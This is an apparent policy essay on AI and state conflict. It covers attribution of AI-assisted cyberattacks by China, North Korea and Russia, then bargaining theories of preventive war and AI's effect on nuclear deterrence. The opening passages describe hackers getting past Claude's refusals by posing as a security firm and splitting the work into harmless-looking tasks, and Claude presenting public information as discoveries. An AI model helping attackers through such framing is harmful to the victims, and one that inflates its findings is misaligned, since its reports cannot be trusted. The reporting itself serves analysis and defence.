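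Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the hackers posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences and split the job into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its findings.

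The campaign eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems because its activity was so sustained, with Claude carrying out several operations a second at the peak. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted victims and the authorities. It publicly blamed China in November, about two months after it first noticed the hackers, but did not publish its evidence for the link to the Chinese state. Other companies can act on such a warning, but a government would want its own intelligence agencies to confirm the link before it retaliated.

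No serious punishment seems to have followed. State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* reports that the disclosure led to congressional letters and agency briefings, but no emergency debate at the United Nations or NATO. It also argues that responsibility is split between the state that directed the attack, the people who tricked the model and the company that ran it. This is probably less of an obstacle than it sounds, because people chose the targets and approved the thefts, and a state can be responsible for what its agents do with a tool no matter how much of the work the tool does.

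There is little sign that the disclosure changed Chinese behaviour. By September 2026 Anthropic was finding that every class of attacker it investigated used the same method, and American officials now suspect China-linked hackers of using another AI tool, Artex, against US agencies. The group Anthropic banned may have moved to a model the company cannot monitor.

### North Korea: the Binance theft

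On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, probably the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. They fooled one employee with a fake job interview, then used one of the company's own AI tools to take over two engineers' computers, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Most of the other methods were familiar, so the case is better evidence of how governments respond to state theft than of what AI adds to it.

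Attribution was quick. TRM Labs and Chainalysis, two companies that trace cryptocurrency, blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor within a day, and the FBI did the same on 31 October, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, which gives investigators a trail that spies do not leave. Investigators also already knew the group. In February 2025, the FBI took five days to blame it for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit (FBI, 2025).

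The FBI published 628 addresses linked to the Binance theft, but it did not name any individuals or establish exactly how the thieves got in (IBTimes UK, *Who Is TraderTraitor?*, 2026). Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

The most effective response, freezing the stolen assets, did not require knowing who the thieves were. Binance and other companies froze about $2.85 billion, most of it within a day. Two weeks after the theft, the US Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain $1.2 billion, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026). Freezing the money works more like denial than punishment, because it reduces what the theft is worth. The hackers were still left with more than $3 billion, and by early December Binance had recovered only $28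 million, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026).

The United States had already punished people involved in earlier North Korean schemes. In November 2025 it sanctioned bankers it accused of laundering the proceeds of cybercrime (WMAL, 2025), and the Justice Department announced five guilty pleas and sought the forfeiture of more than $15 million. Further sanctions followed in March 2026. On 28 October the Treasury sanctioned ten people and one organisation over schemes in which North Koreans use false identities to get jobs at foreign companies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Sanctions Facilitators Of North Korean IT Worker Schemes Targeting Businesses* (2026). The Binance theft happened the next day, although the hackers had begun preparing it in June.

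These penalties were far smaller than the gains. One Russian on the October list had allegedly handled just over $3 million for North Korean officials, while the hackers took roughly two thousand times as much from Binance. North Korea is also under heavy sanctions for its nuclear weapons whether or not it steals, so it has little to gain by stopping, much like Iraq in the 1990s. Fortune (2025) reported that North Korea stole a record amount of cryptocurrency in 2025, and the Binance theft was four times as large as the Bybit theft. It might have stolen more without the sanctions, but there is no sign that they made it cautious. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026.

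North Korean hackers make more direct use of AI in a campaign called FaceStealer. According to the Justice Department, they used deepfake videos and fraudulent online meetings to steal more than $400 million over 18 months. The department announced in November 2026 that the FBI had disrupted the campaign. The FBI seized the cloud servers behind it and more than 900 webcam videos of victims. The seizure may only slow the hackers down, because they can rent new servers.

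### Russia: a group that had been punished before

Hackers used Claude against Ukraine and other European countries. Anthropic linked them to Midnight Blizzard because their targets and methods resembled those of Russian state spies and matched public reporting on the group. Microsoft had described part of the campaign, an operation against hotel guests, in July 2026, and Anthropic published its findings in September. Anthropic disrupted the activity and shared intelligence with the authorities.

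Midnight Blizzard had already faced a much tougher response. The United States took about four months to formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service, which runs the group, for breaking into American agencies through software made by SolarWinds. When it did so in April 2021, it also imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats, but the group kept spying. Russia may value the intelligence more than the diplomats, particularly now that it is at war with Ukraine.

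### How AI changes an investigation

An advanced attack used to narrow the list of suspects, because few groups outside governments had the staff to run one. AI has made that clue less useful, and Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to target 42 organisations, including political parties and news outlets, and breached at least 14 of them.

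Code is also a weaker clue to an attacker's identity. The Chinese campaign relied mostly on free tools that anyone can download, and Midnight Blizzard's malware kept changing as AI rewrote it. An investigator who compares such code with samples from earlier attacks may find no match, or too many to identify the attacker.

AI can also help an attacker impersonate someone else. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic copied the style of particular Telegram channels and had Claude remove signs that the text was AI-generated. An attacker could similarly ask a model for code in the style of another country's hackers. Framing that country convincingly would be harder, because the attacker would also have to choose targets that country would choose, and might have to skip targets the attacker wanted to hit.

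AI also helps investigators. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the Chinese campaign. AI-run attacks can also leave more evidence, such as the noisy traces from the automated attack that Google reported in November 2026. In the Chinese campaign, Claude kept a written record of its progress so that one hacker could take over from another. The Hunan group's system saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. If investigators can get files like these, they may learn what the attackers were looking for, which is hard to tell from malware alone.

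### What AI companies' records add

A company that provides an AI model may see an attack before the victim does. The victim's records usually begin when the intruder arrives, but the company may hold the instructions, drafts and target lists that came earlier. Anthropic says this early access to evidence often lets it disrupt propaganda campaigns before they reach an audience.

These records identify an account, but connecting it to a government takes other evidence. In the Central African case, Anthropic began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project investigating the Russian mercenary group, whose researchers independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic then linked the propagandist to a branch of Wagner that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in 2023. Without this help, the company might have seen only a user in Bangui writing scripts for a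 local radio station.

Attackers also hide from the company by using foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and buying access through middlemen. Some steal the digital keys that customers use to reach the model, which makes the attack look like the customers' work. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month on stolen keys. If a state used keys stolen from a company in a rival country, a hasty investigator might blame the rival.

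Even accurate records may not persuade other governments. In the same report that described Chinese hacking, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Beijing can therefore dismiss the findings as a competitor's complaint. An American agency could examine the records and vouch for them, but allies would then have to trust the agency.

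Finally, a provider has records only of how its own models are used. An attacker that runs a model on its own computers leaves no records with an outside company, so investigators must rely on intelligence, motive and traces in the victim's network. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, raises this problem in discussing Anthropic's data on 832 accounts, about two thirds of which used AI to write malware. More sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. States with capable models of their own have the least need to use an American company's, and each public exposure gives them another reason to use their own.

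## Why would a state attack a rival that is only growing stronger?

A preventive attack targets a state that may have done no harm yet, and the attacker immediately loses lives, money and reputation. Two governments that know this should be able to reach a settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them, and much of the later work on preventive war starts from his answer.

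### Why war is a puzzle

In Fearon's simplest example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each person $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

The same holds between states of unequal strength. If state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and A and B would lose cA and cB by fighting (measured as shares of the prize), then both prefer peace whenever a settlement gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. Political scientists call this gap the bargaining range. It exists at any balance of power because both sides lose something by fighting. A weak state gets a smaller share but still has no reason to fight for more.

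The argument assumes only that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize or make up the difference with money or favours. Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, look impossible to divide. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), replies that the two sides could avoid fighting by drawing lots for such a prize, with odds that match their chances in a war. But whoever lost the draw could refuse to accept the result.

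Fearon accepts that leaders are sometimes foolish and sometimes leave others to suffer the consequences of their wars. But he finds two reasons why even sensible leaders might fail to reach a deal that avoids war. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. In 1904 Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise. Japan could not correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and a detailed explanation would have given away its plan of attack.

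The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when nobody is bluffing or mistaken. Powell thinks his colleagues have paid it too little attention. Better information doesn't always prevent war. Britain became readier to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted, because it learned that it would rather fight his government than satisfy it.

### A model of decline

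A power shift is a change over time in what each side could win by fighting. To see how one can lead to war, suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, such as a year's income from a disputed territory. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize for good. One state is in decline. It would win a war with probability p1 today, but only p2 from the next period onwards. Fighting costs it c, once. It values the future less than the present, so it multiplies the value of anything it receives by d, a number between 0 and 1, for each period it has to wait.

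Keeping the prize for ever is worth 1 + d + d² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − d). On average, then, attacking today is worth

p1/(1 − d) − c

Now suppose the declining state holds back. The rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it will offer generous terms, but it can't offer more than the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. From the next period it is stronger, and it will offer only just enough to prevent a war. By then a war would be worth p2/(1 − d) − c to the declining state. If that number is negative, the declining state would sooner give up the prize than fight for it, and it gets nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + d × max(0, p2/(1 − d) − c), where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets. The declining state attacks if

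p1/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, p2/(1 − d) − c)

In an illustrative case that does not describe any real pair of states, d = 0.9, p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.3 and c = 0.5. Keeping the prize for ever is worth 10, so war today is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 to the declining state. A war in the next period would be worth only 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25. The declining state attacks because war today is worth more to it than peace.

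The declining state attacks even though a better deal exists. If the rising state would also lose 0.5 by fighting, war today is worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 to it. A permanent split of 0.6 to the declining state and 0.4 to the rising one would be worth 6 and 4, and both would prefer that to war. But once the balance has shifted, the rising state can cut its rival's share to 0.25 without provoking a fight. The declining state expects this, so it does not believe the promise of 0.6. The rising state is worse off too, because it ends up in a war it would have made concessions to avoid.

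The table shows the effect of changing one number while keeping the others fixed. If war and peace are worth the same to the state, it is assumed to keep the peace.

| Change to the example | Value of war today | Most that peace can be worth | Does the declining state attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Later chance of winning (p2) is 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 | No |
| Cost of fighting (c) is 3 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
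| Cost of fighting (c) is 5 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Value placed on the next period (d) is 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 | No |

The temptation disappears if the decline is small enough that p2 is at least 0.55, because generous terms today can then make up for slightly worse terms later. It also disappears if the government is short-sighted enough to take the whole prize now and worry less about what follows.

Raising the cost of war, c, from 0.5 to 3 reduces the advantage of war over peace only from 2.25 to 2. A costlier war is also a weaker threat for the declining state to make later, so it can expect worse treatment in peacetime as well. Once c passes 3, the declining state has no later threat to lose, and each further increase in c reduces the advantage of attacking by the same amount. The temptation to attack disappears when c exceeds 5, which is half of everything the two states are fighting over. Making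 war somewhat more costly may therefore do little to deter a preventive attack, but making it disastrous would deter one.

### Fear of the peace

Fearon stresses that the declining state in this example attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It doesn't expect the rival to start a war, and it doesn't have to think the rival unusually greedy or dishonest. Any state in the rival's position would want to renegotiate, and both sides know this from the start.

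The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit now to fight later over any cut in its share, the rising state would not cut it, and the declining state would have no need to attack today. Schelling's example of an army that burns the bridges behind it is a commitment of this kind. But a state that has grown weaker will usually prefer a poor deal to a war it expects to lose, and its rival knows this.

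Fearon uses Germany in 1914 as an example. German leaders thought that Russia's army was growing dangerously fast. Even if it never attacked, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and encourage the Slavic peoples of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally, to break away. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, because each time Russia pushed a little further, Austria would have been better off giving way than fighting.

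The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders seem to have hoped, at the start of the crisis, that Russia would let Austria punish Serbia without a general war. Their fear of decline made them willing to risk one, but they also misjudged how Russia would respond. Fearon suspects that preventive motives usually combine with other causes in this way.

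### The same problem in other forms

The example assumes that the rising state will later take everything it can get. Powell instead asks how much it could credibly promise its rival. Once its chance of winning has risen to 0.7, the rising state could secure 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 by fighting, so it will never settle for less. That leaves at most 3.5 of the 10 for its rival. Peace would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15 to the rival, which is more than the 3.25 in the example but still less than the 5.5 it would get from war.

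Powell generalizes this reasoning to show that bargaining must break down if the amount one side could secure by fighting rises by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount that peace saves. In the example, the rising state could secure 3.5 by fighting today and 6.5 by fighting next period, or 5.85 after discounting, a rise of 2.35. A war today would leave the two states with 5.5 and 3.5, a total of 9, so peace saves only 1, which is less than the rise.

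Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, also found this mechanism in models of coups and civil wars. For example, a rich elite that has lost power may be able to stage a coup only during an economic crisis. The new government would promise low taxes to prevent the coup, but it will have no reason to keep them low once the crisis has passed, so the elite stages the coup during the crisis. Rebels may likewise refuse a good offer from a government that is weak now but will probably recover.

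Preemptive attacks fit the same pattern. In Fearon's $100 example, suppose that whoever strikes first wins three times out of four. Striking first is then worth $75 − $20 = $55, and no split of $100 gives both people that much. Both would prefer an even split to a fight, but neither can trust the other not to strike first. Powell treats this as a very fast power shift, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes wars by itself. The European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons for some time before July 1914, so the advantage alone cannot explain why they went to war then. He thinks it more often narrows the range of acceptable deals, which makes other problems more dangerous.

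States can also shift the balance of power by making concessions. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The islands were hardly worth a war, but the Finns refused because they feared he would use the advantage to press for more. The Soviet Union invaded that winter. Powell applies the same reasoning to Czechoslovakia in 1938 and to the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel took from Syria in 1967.

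Concessions of this kind do not always lead to war. In a later model that Powell discusses, Fearon found that a state can keep giving up territory without ever preferring to fight, as long as each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The state is just willing to accept each demand. War becomes a danger when a small concession produces a sudden jump in power, as when a state gives up the only mountain pass on its border. Powell adds that if war does lasting damage, the jump may have to be fairly large before anyone fights over it.

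A state may also attack because it finds deterrence too expensive to keep up, even if power is not shifting. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States could deter a Soviet nuclear attack by staying constantly ready for one, but he feared that the cost, if it went on indefinitely, would "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the United States might have to consider starting a war at the moment that suited it best. Powell shows that such a war can make sense to a patient government if the fighting would destroy less than the two sides spend on deterring each other. Eisenhower did not start a war, and the United States kept paying for deterrence for nearly four more decades.

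### How large and how fast must the shift be?

In the worked example, fighting causes a one-time loss, which matters little to a government that cares a great deal about the future. Powell also considers a war that permanently destroys part of what the states are fighting over. If both states are very patient and the war would destroy a fifth of it, his condition for war requires the declining state's chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If the war would destroy a third, the fall has to exceed 50 points. If it would destroy half or more, no fall is large enough to meet the condition.

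Those are big changes for a single period. Powell's 2004 paper mentions his earlier finding that differences in economic growth appear to shift military power too slowly to cause war in this way. He admits, though, that it is very hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. The finding is awkward for a theory that people often use to explain how established powers respond to fast-growing economies.

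Krainin (2015) considers the whole course of a decline instead of one step at a time, and finds that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist. In an adapted version of the example, the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.5, then to 0.4 and finally to 0.3, one step per period. On Powell's more generous assumption, a single drop to 0.5 would not cause war, because peace could still be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95, more than the 5.5 the declining state expects from fighting. But if all three drops are coming, the rising state cannot offer enough. Handing over the entire prize for three periods would be worth only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. After that it could credibly promise no more than 3.5, which is worth about 2.55 after discounting for the wait. Peace would therefore be worth at most 5.26, and the declining state would still prefer war.

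Krainin also finds that a power shift may cause a war only after a delay. A state that expects to stay strong for five years and then decline sharply has little reason to fight in the first year. It can enjoy its present share and attack shortly before the decline begins. A few years of peace are therefore weak evidence that a coming shift is harmless. But this calculation requires a government to look far ahead and trust its forecast of the balance of power. The theory also takes the size of the shift as given, so it doesn't address how far AI could shift that balance.

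### Testing the theory in the laboratory

Historical wars are few and each have several causes, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) had people play a bargaining game for real money. Only some versions of the game contained a commitment problem, in which one player's position would improve and that player could then go back on a deal. Quek also varied whether players had private information, the other main cause of war in Fearon's theory.

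Conflict was much more common when there was a commitment problem. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. This supports Powell's complaint that his colleagues had focused too much on information, at least for disputes where one side expects to decline.

One objection to Quek's experiment is that a player who trusts the wrong person loses a few dollars, whereas a government may lose a war. Quek answers that the theory depends on how the possible outcomes compare with one another, and the game reproduced that comparison. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of the logic, but the players knew the rules and could see how the shift would affect them, while a government has to guess how strong its rival will become. To check the result against a real decision, Quek studied Japan before it attacked the United States in 1941. An American oil embargo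 was draining Japan's fuel reserves while American shipyards were building a much larger fleet, so Japanese leaders had reason to think their chances would only get worse.

In a newer experiment on power shifts, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high costs of fighting almost eliminated preventive wars, provided that the rising player's first offer was large enough. The size of the offer also matters in the worked example, where the declining state compares war with the best offer it could receive today. If the rising state offered less than the whole prize, war would be more tempting, even in cases where a generous offer would have kept the peace.

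### Could the states bargain over the shift itself?

In the worked example, the two states bargain over the prize but have no control over the power shift. Chadefaux (2011) objects in *Bargaining over power* that real states often negotiate over power too. A rising state could give up some of its future strength by scrapping weapons or pulling troops back from a border. Its promises would then be believable because it could no longer profit by breaking them. When Chadefaux adds this option to a standard model, war never occurs, however large or fast the shift would have been.

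In the worked example, too, the rival would have no reason to attack if the rising state limited its growth so that the rival's chance of winning fell only to 0.55. The rising state would then receive 4.5 instead of the 3.5 it expects from war. Fearon himself had noticed this possibility, and pointed to the old European custom by which a state that gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains.

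Chadefaux gives many examples. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a British attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States agreed to destroy 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones, although it could have outbuilt every other country. After the Second World War, France and West Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which could give early warning if either began to rearm. Chadefaux suspects that historians have missed many more cases, because a government that expects trouble may quietly decide not to build the weapons.

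These cases show that such bargains are possible, but it is hard to know how many wars they prevented. Britain and the United States might well have stayed at peace without a naval treaty. Japan also signed the treaty, announced in 1934 that it would withdraw, and was at war with both countries seven years later. A state that gives up ships can build new ones, so the bargain lasts only as long as rebuilding is slow enough for other states to notice and respond.

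Chadefaux also explains why states might fail to reach such a bargain:

- Some capabilities do not come in small amounts. A state either has a nuclear weapon or it does not, so it may have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that it would itself be in danger.
- The source of a state's power may be something it wants for other reasons. China, for instance, might refuse to slow its economy merely to calm its neighbours, because growth also makes its people richer.
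- The two states may differ in patience. A rising state that cares mostly about the present may refuse to give up what it has now, even if that would spare it a war with a rival that looks further ahead.

Knowledge and skill are a further difficulty because a state cannot easily hand them over or forget them. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because they usually need soldiers, factories or territory to have much military effect, and a state can limit those instead. He also assumes that each side can see what the other has given up, but this may not hold if a rival can arm in secret.

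The objection therefore narrows the theory without refuting it. Explaining a preventive war requires both a coming power shift and a reason why the rising state could not, or would not, limit its own growth. If the rising state won't limit its growth because it values the growth itself, it is accepting some risk of attack to keep the benefits.

### How would fighting solve the problem?

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, raise a different objection. If a commitment problem causes a war, the war should end only when the problem is gone. In the simple model, war removes the problem because the winner takes everything and the loser can never threaten it again. But by their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total victory, with both sides still able to fight. If the two sides could trust a settlement then, it is unclear why they could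 not have trusted one before the war.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev think the theory can survive this objection. They model war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. Either side can accept a settlement, collect its share and then launch a surprise attack, which gives it a large advantage in the next battle. Each side would like to deter such an attack by threatening a long and ruinous war, but both know that the victim would rather make peace again as soon as possible. The threat is therefore not believable, and neither side dares to settle.

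Fighting gradually changes this. Each battle uses up resources on both sides, so there is less to gain from breaking a peace. Eventually a settlement that would have collapsed at the beginning can hold. By then the two sides may have used up resources worth more than the prize, and both may be worse off than when they started. The model helps to explain why wars often end when the combatants are close to exhaustion. Leventoğlu and Slantchev also conclude from it that large, rapid power shifts are necessary but not sufficient for this kind of war.

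Their answer works better for preemption than for prevention because the shift in their model comes from the advantage of surprise. Exhaustion can make a surprise attack pointless, but it does not stop one state's economy or technology from growing faster than the other's. To address a long-term decline, a limited war has to change the future balance of power more directly, for example by taking territory, destroying factories or imposing limits on weapons. In 1991 the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped well short of Baghdad, but the ceasefire still imposed the disarmament terms that Saddam Hussein later stopped obeying. A war or raid that leaves the source of a rival's growth intact only delays the rival's rise, and the attacker may face the same choice a few years later.

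## Would advanced AI shift power enough to make war tempting?

Analysts disagree about how far AI could shift the balance of power. Some expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Others expect it to gain a useful military edge but think nuclear-armed rivals would remain about as hard to conquer as they are now.

### The case for a decisive advantage

The case usually begins with AI that does AI research. A better model helps engineers build the next one sooner, that one helps even more, and progress may accelerate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls such an acceleration an "intelligence explosion" and cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years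 of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

A small lead would then matter much more. If progress were ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the normal pace. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that a lead of a few months might be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects similar claims, including that the leader could at some point hold or widen its lead indefinitely, leaving rivals no later chance to catch up.

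Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues lists four things that enthusiasts think AGI could give a state: weapons and cyberattacks that others cannot stop, defences that work even against a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's politics. Growth would probably take longest to change the military balance. Powell doubted that growth causes preventive war, but he was considering ordinary growth, and his evidence would not cover an economy that doubled every year or two.

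### Why a promise of restraint might fail

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy examines a forecast that great powers will attack a rival's data centres or power supply to stop it from building superintelligence alone. He explains the danger as a commitment problem. A country that breaks a treaty today can expect others to shun it and trade with it less. Nobody could impose such penalties on a country with a decisive strategic advantage, so it could break any promise it had made before gaining that advantage.

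In Delaney's version, the rivals would much rather accept another country's superintelligence than risk a nuclear war, if that country could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave other countries alone. Without a guarantee, they would have to rely on its goodwill. Delaney thinks there is a more than 50% chance that a country building superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

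If the declining state in the earlier worked example expected to have no chance of winning a later war, peace would be worth at most 1, the whole of today's prize, and the advantage of attacking would double from 2.25 to 4.5. But attacking would still stop being worthwhile once the state's losses from fighting exceeded 5, the same threshold as before. In the model, losing everything is worth zero, but a government that expected foreign rule or mass killing might consider it far worse and accept heavier losses from fighting.

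Nuclear weapons make it dangerous to attack a nuclear-armed leader in AI now, and they limit what that leader could later take from a nuclear-armed rival. Delaney's argument therefore holds only if AI will remove the rival's nuclear protection and the rival acts while the leader's is still in place.

### Fearon's reply

Fearon, whose 1995 article supplied the theory that Delaney uses, doubts that AI will produce such a shift. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to make nuclear-armed states much easier to conquer.

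Before 1945, a small, poor country without a strong ally was nearly helpless against a determined great power. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, where size, strength and skill decide the outcome. Crises between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. An AI-driven economic boom would therefore help a country much less in a crisis between nuclear powers than in a conflict without nuclear weapons.

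To change this, AI would have to enable either a disarming first strike, which destroys a rival's nuclear weapons before it can use them, or a near-perfect defence against nuclear attack. Fearon complains that people can always imagine an AI that does both, and he compares such debates to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. A state could protect the computers that control its nuclear weapons from AI hacking by disconnecting them from outside networks. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could then brainwash the officers who run them, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be anyone's main worry by then.

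He thinks it is more useful to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics or predict which plan a general will choose by tossing a coin in a private room. It also could not forecast an event that depends on thousands of interactions it cannot observe, however well it reasons.

### A disarming strike

To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker has to find submarines, missile trucks, bombers and buried warheads and destroy them at almost the same time, using sensors and missiles that must nearly all work. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.9% chance against each one. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single submarine can carry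 as many as 200 warheads, so one surviving submarine could be enough to ruin the attacker's victory.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how confident an attacker needs to be. Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds, V the gain if it does, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attack itself. The strike is worth trying only if

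V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

The table uses arbitrary units, with I at 10 and D at 1,000.

| Chance that the strike succeeds (π) | Gain needed to justify it (V) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 683 |
| 0.9 | 122 |
| 0.99 | 20 |

The gain needed falls by a factor of six between 90% and 99%, so a leader would need to know which figure was right. Fearon doubts that AI could settle this. A disarming strike happens once and nobody can rehearse it at full scale, whereas engineers can learn from the failures of an air traffic system that handles thousands of flights a day. A simulation would depend on assumptions that the attacker could not check. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy, asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

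The same paper treats the AGI race very differently from a nuclear standoff. It assumes that the loser is completely dominated and cannot retaliate, so holding back does not make a state any safer. That conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the loser cannot retaliate. If the loser keeps a few submarines that can still fire, D re-enters the calculation and the winner has to be careful again.

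The target would also respond, perhaps by building decoys or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could move its missile submarines to Lake Qinghai and the United States could use Lake Superior, where enemy ships could not follow. Hackers might disable the communications that a rival needs to launch its weapons, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored the system.

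### A near-perfect defence

Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence is even less likely than a disarming strike. Some modern missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and cheap decoys give the defender many more objects to track. A state could also avoid using missiles by hiding small nuclear devices in its rival's cities, much as smugglers get large amounts of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel very long distances.

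Some of these countermeasures would make the world more dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could be acquired by someone who would misuse it, and a missile that accepts no messages after launch cannot be called off. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence could be expensive and create new risks. He also thinks that better first-strike technology could make each side more afraid that the other will strike first in a crisis, though he considers a planned attack outside a crisis unlikely.

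Under Fearon's conclusion, AI could still help a country seize territory that its nuclear-armed rival does not consider vital, or defeat one of the many countries without nuclear weapons. For example, China might use AI-guided missiles to disable American bases at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon also allows that a state could gain a large temporary advantage if its AI removed every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's networks, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

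### Could AI make the impossible affordable?

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has protected nuclear deterrence so far. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can build more missiles than the defender can afford to stop. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender would win that competition. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s.

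A country that leads in AI could build several huge systems at once. Satellites could look for the faint wakes of submarines, and underwater drones could follow any submarines the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, which might reduce the death toll from tens of millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to strike.

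Pimpale's numbers do not quite support his conclusion, because a tenfold fall would reduce the price of his interceptor to $1 million, which only matches the missile. Getting to $100,000 would take a hundredfold fall. He estimates the savings from the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and overheads make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold, so a tenfold saving also requires much cheaper manufacturing and components. He expects this for parts such as star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. A star tracker can cost over $100,000, although its materials may cost a few thousand.

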